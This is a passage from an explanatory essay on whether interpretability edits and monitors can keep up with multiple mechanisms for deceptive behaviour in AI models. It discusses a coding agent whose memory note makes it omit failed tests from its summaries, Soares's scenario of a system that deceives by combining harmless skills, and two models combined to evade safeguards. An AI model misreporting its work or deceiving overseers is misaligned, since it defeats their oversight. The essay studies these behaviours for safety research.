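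In the mildest scenario, developers leave the model itself unchanged but turn it into an agent by giving it tools, a memory and a program that runs it repeatedly until it finishes a task. The agent's goals may then be stored partly in the memory, where a probe trained on the model's activations can't detect them. Suppose a coding agent keeps a file of notes, and one note is an instruction to leave failed tests out of its summaries. An engineer could ablate every direction linked to concealment and still get misleading summaries, because the model is only following the note. The note is at least an easy realizer to remove once somebody finds it, because it is in plain text.

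In other scenarios, the architecture changes, as it did when transformers replaced recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. Much of the earlier interpretability work then lost its value. Mamba, a more recent architecture, has no explicit attention, but Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that its computation is equivalent to an implicit form of attention. They had to find this equivalence before they could adapt tools built for transformers.

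AI systems that design other systems might produce stranger mechanisms. MoSSAIC cites a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Some of its parts were not connected to the path from input to output, but they were essential because they affected their neighbors through electromagnetic coupling. Someone reading the wiring diagram would have dismissed these parts, even though removing them would have changed how the circuit behaved. In the most radical scenarios, a system rewrites its own architecture faster than researchers can study each version.

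The examples show that individual steps in these scenarios are possible, but MoSSAIC offers no measurements showing that mechanisms have multiplied as models improved. The forecast also depends on how fast the tools for studying mechanisms improve, and AI may speed that up too.

### Blocking a thought but not its cause

One of MoSSAIC's scenarios comes from *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Developers train a system not to have deceptive thoughts, and they shut down anything that looks like the start of one. But the system still has aims it could achieve more easily by misleading people. As it works toward those aims, it combines general problem-solving skills, none deceptive in itself, and ends up misleading people.

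The developers can't fix this by removing the skills, because the system's usefulness depends on them. They have blocked one mechanism for deception but left the pressure that produced it. On this argument, greater capability makes the problem worse, since a better problem-solver will find more ways to reach the same result.

This is also a scenario. In the closest experiments, described in the previous section, researchers penalized a direction or a set of features during training, and the unwanted trait came back by other means. The pressure there came from training data that kept rewarding bad answers, so the experiments didn't test pressure that comes from the system's own aims during reasoning, as in Soares's story.

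The argument also leaves room for a reductionist approach. If every route to deception serves the same aim, an engineer who could find and change that aim wouldn't need a list of the routes. Whether capable models represent their aims in a form that engineers can edit is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

### The forecast of convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, with pictures and text as two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

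"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend toward simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. But other pressures can compete with these. In the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, training on more tasks reduced the number of valid circuits, but adding neurons increased it enormously.

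To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists:

score = (items on both lists) / 10

averaged over all the pictures. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models agreed more with vision models, and among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks agreed more with one another. Still, the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

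### Tests of the hypothesis

The scores depend heavily on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, both models may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a large set, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The two kinds of model still agreed about broad categories. The paper also found that on reasoning benchmarks, recent language models no longer followed the trend of closer agreement with greater capability.

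Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates some similarity scores. Wider models look more alike by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and measured the scores that mismatched pairs produced. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange a whole set of items. After the correction, its correlation with a language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models are becoming more similar in which items they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement.

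In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that such measures test different criteria, so their results can differ without contradicting one another. Results also depend on the captions used. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that, across 21 language models, capability correlated with vision-language agreement at 0.66 for detailed human-written captions and at 0.26 for short synthetic ones. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

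Most of this dispute is about pictures and text, but a safety engineer usually wants to compare language models. Models of the same kind agree much more. In Koepke and colleagues' larger sets, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored 0.35 to 0.62. Six language models from different families also ranked the similarities between detailed captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These results support convergence among language models, where it would be most useful for control if similar representations respond to similar edits.

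### Similar representations, different edits

They needn't. Suppose two models have exactly the same activations on every input, so that any measure of similarity gives them a perfect score. Model A reads the drive toward a false account along w = (0.6, 0.8), as in earlier sections, while model B reads it along x = (0.8, −0.6). Each gives a false account when its drive is above 4. On the activation h = (10, 5), both do:

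w·h = 6 + 4 = 10 and x·h = 8 − 3 = 5

Ablating w changes the activation to h' = (4, −3), which gives

w·h' = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and x·h' = 3.2 + 1.8 = 5

The edit removes A's drive completely and leaves B's untouched. To predict whether an edit will transfer, researchers have to compare how models use their activations as well as the activations themselves.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found signs of such a difference in 16 language models working on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that models encode questions alike but work out answers differently. The high early figure is weak evidence of learned agreement, since networks with random weights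 scored 0.864 with one another, but this doesn't explain the later drop.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the effects of activations directly. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then compared how 23 language models arrange these directions. Similarity rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. This doesn't contradict Usama and Chang's result, because two models could have similar arrangements and still move toward different words on a given problem. Similarity also increased with model size but leveled off at about a billion parameters, far below the size of today's leading systems.

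### Moving a steering vector to another model

Two models usually store the same information in different coordinates, so researchers have to translate a vector from one model before using it in another. Murphy and Brostow translated vectors with a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. They fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. If the translation works, the side effects should carry over too, so that steering toward "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". In late layers, the side effects of the translated vectors had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. The best linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of that map's correlation. These vectors steered toward words, and a preference for a word is much simpler than a disposition to deceive.

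Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, studied more complex behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy. They described each behavior's direction by its cosine similarity with the activations for 300 ordinary prompts, which gave 300 numbers they could compare across models. Directions for the same behavior had an average similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between those models and Gemma. Steering with a direction averaged from other models raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points in a model that had not contributed to the average. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that made the directions most similar across families, so 0.79 is probably somewhat high.

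A direction found in a small model can also work in a much larger one. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters that makes its reasoning shorter and less doubtful. After translation, the direction had the same effect in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. This is good evidence that greater size doesn't always spread a mechanism out so much that an edit can't change it. But all the models came from one family, and the researchers tuned the steering strength for each. A tool that turns the small model's activations into written explanations also worked on two larger models, but much less well.

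Translating steering vectors matters even between models in the same family. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers took steering vectors that improve reasoning from two fine-tuned siblings of a Qwen2.5 base model and added them to the base model unchanged. The transferred vectors produced 38% and 32% of the gain from the base model's own vectors. An edit may therefore lose much of its effect when developers retrain a model, even if the architecture stays the same. However, a translated vector doesn't always need to closely resemble the model's own. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that translated emotion vectors steered some models selectively even though their cosine similarity with the models' own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29.

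The test closest to a dangerous disposition gave the least encouraging result. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and counted how many of their answers to 115 non-coding questions contained stray code. Directions translated from another model family lowered the count by 13 to 46 answers in six of the 12 pairings. But random directions did about as well, so the translated directions may only have disrupted the receiving models. In three of the four models, the model's own direction had a larger effect than random directions.

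### Shared maps and separate routes

Even if models converged completely, each could still have several mechanisms for the same behavior. The Platonic hypothesis is about differences between models, whereas MoSSAIC and Soares mainly discuss the alternatives open to a single system. Two drivers with identical maps of a city can plan identical routes, and a more detailed map usually shows more routes. Engineers might therefore find that all capable models share the same mechanisms and that the list grows with each generation.

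Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks also applies better to knowledge than to dispositions. An accurate representation of the world helps with almost any task, so they expect models to converge on one. They accept that systems built for a special purpose might not converge. Concealing a mistake is useful only in certain situations, and their argument doesn't imply that training would lead every model to do it in the same way.

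There is little evidence on whether a larger model has more mechanisms for the same behavior. Larger Qwen 2.5 models had higher-dimensional refusal cones, but a single mechanism can produce a cone. The larger Llama model recovered from steering more often than smaller models, but it also differed from them in other ways. A better test would be to train the same unwanted behavior into models of several sizes from one family and find the smallest set of edits that stops it in each. If the number of edits needed grew with size while the models' representations became more alike, both forecasts would be right.

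### Causes outside any one model

Some behavior depends on how people combine several models. MoSSAIC cites a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues used two models together to produce vulnerable code without breaking the safeguards of either. The better-protected model did only parts of the task that were harmless on their own. An edit that made this model better at refusing harmful requests might have changed nothing, because the model never received a harmful request.

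MoSSAIC also draws on Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, in which competitive pressure leads AI to gradually replace people across the economy. AI replaces programmers in one version and managers in another, but the same pressure drives both. This is multiple realizability on the scale of an economy, though it is again a scenario rather than a finding.

An engineer who tested each model alone could miss such problems, because they arise partly from how the models are arranged. For an interventionist, that arrangement is then a possible place to intervene, and changing it may not require knowing what goes on inside the models.

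### A narrower aim for interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and judges methods by whether they make measurable progress on them.

Interpretability can support monitoring without a complete explanation. Monitoring requires less than editing, because a monitor only has to detect signs of a disposition, while an edit has to block every mechanism behind it without damaging the model's other abilities. If several mechanisms depend on the same information, such as the fact that a test has failed, a monitor that reads that information may cover them all. It can still miss a mechanism that doesn't use that information, so developers have to keep testing their monitors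 as models change.
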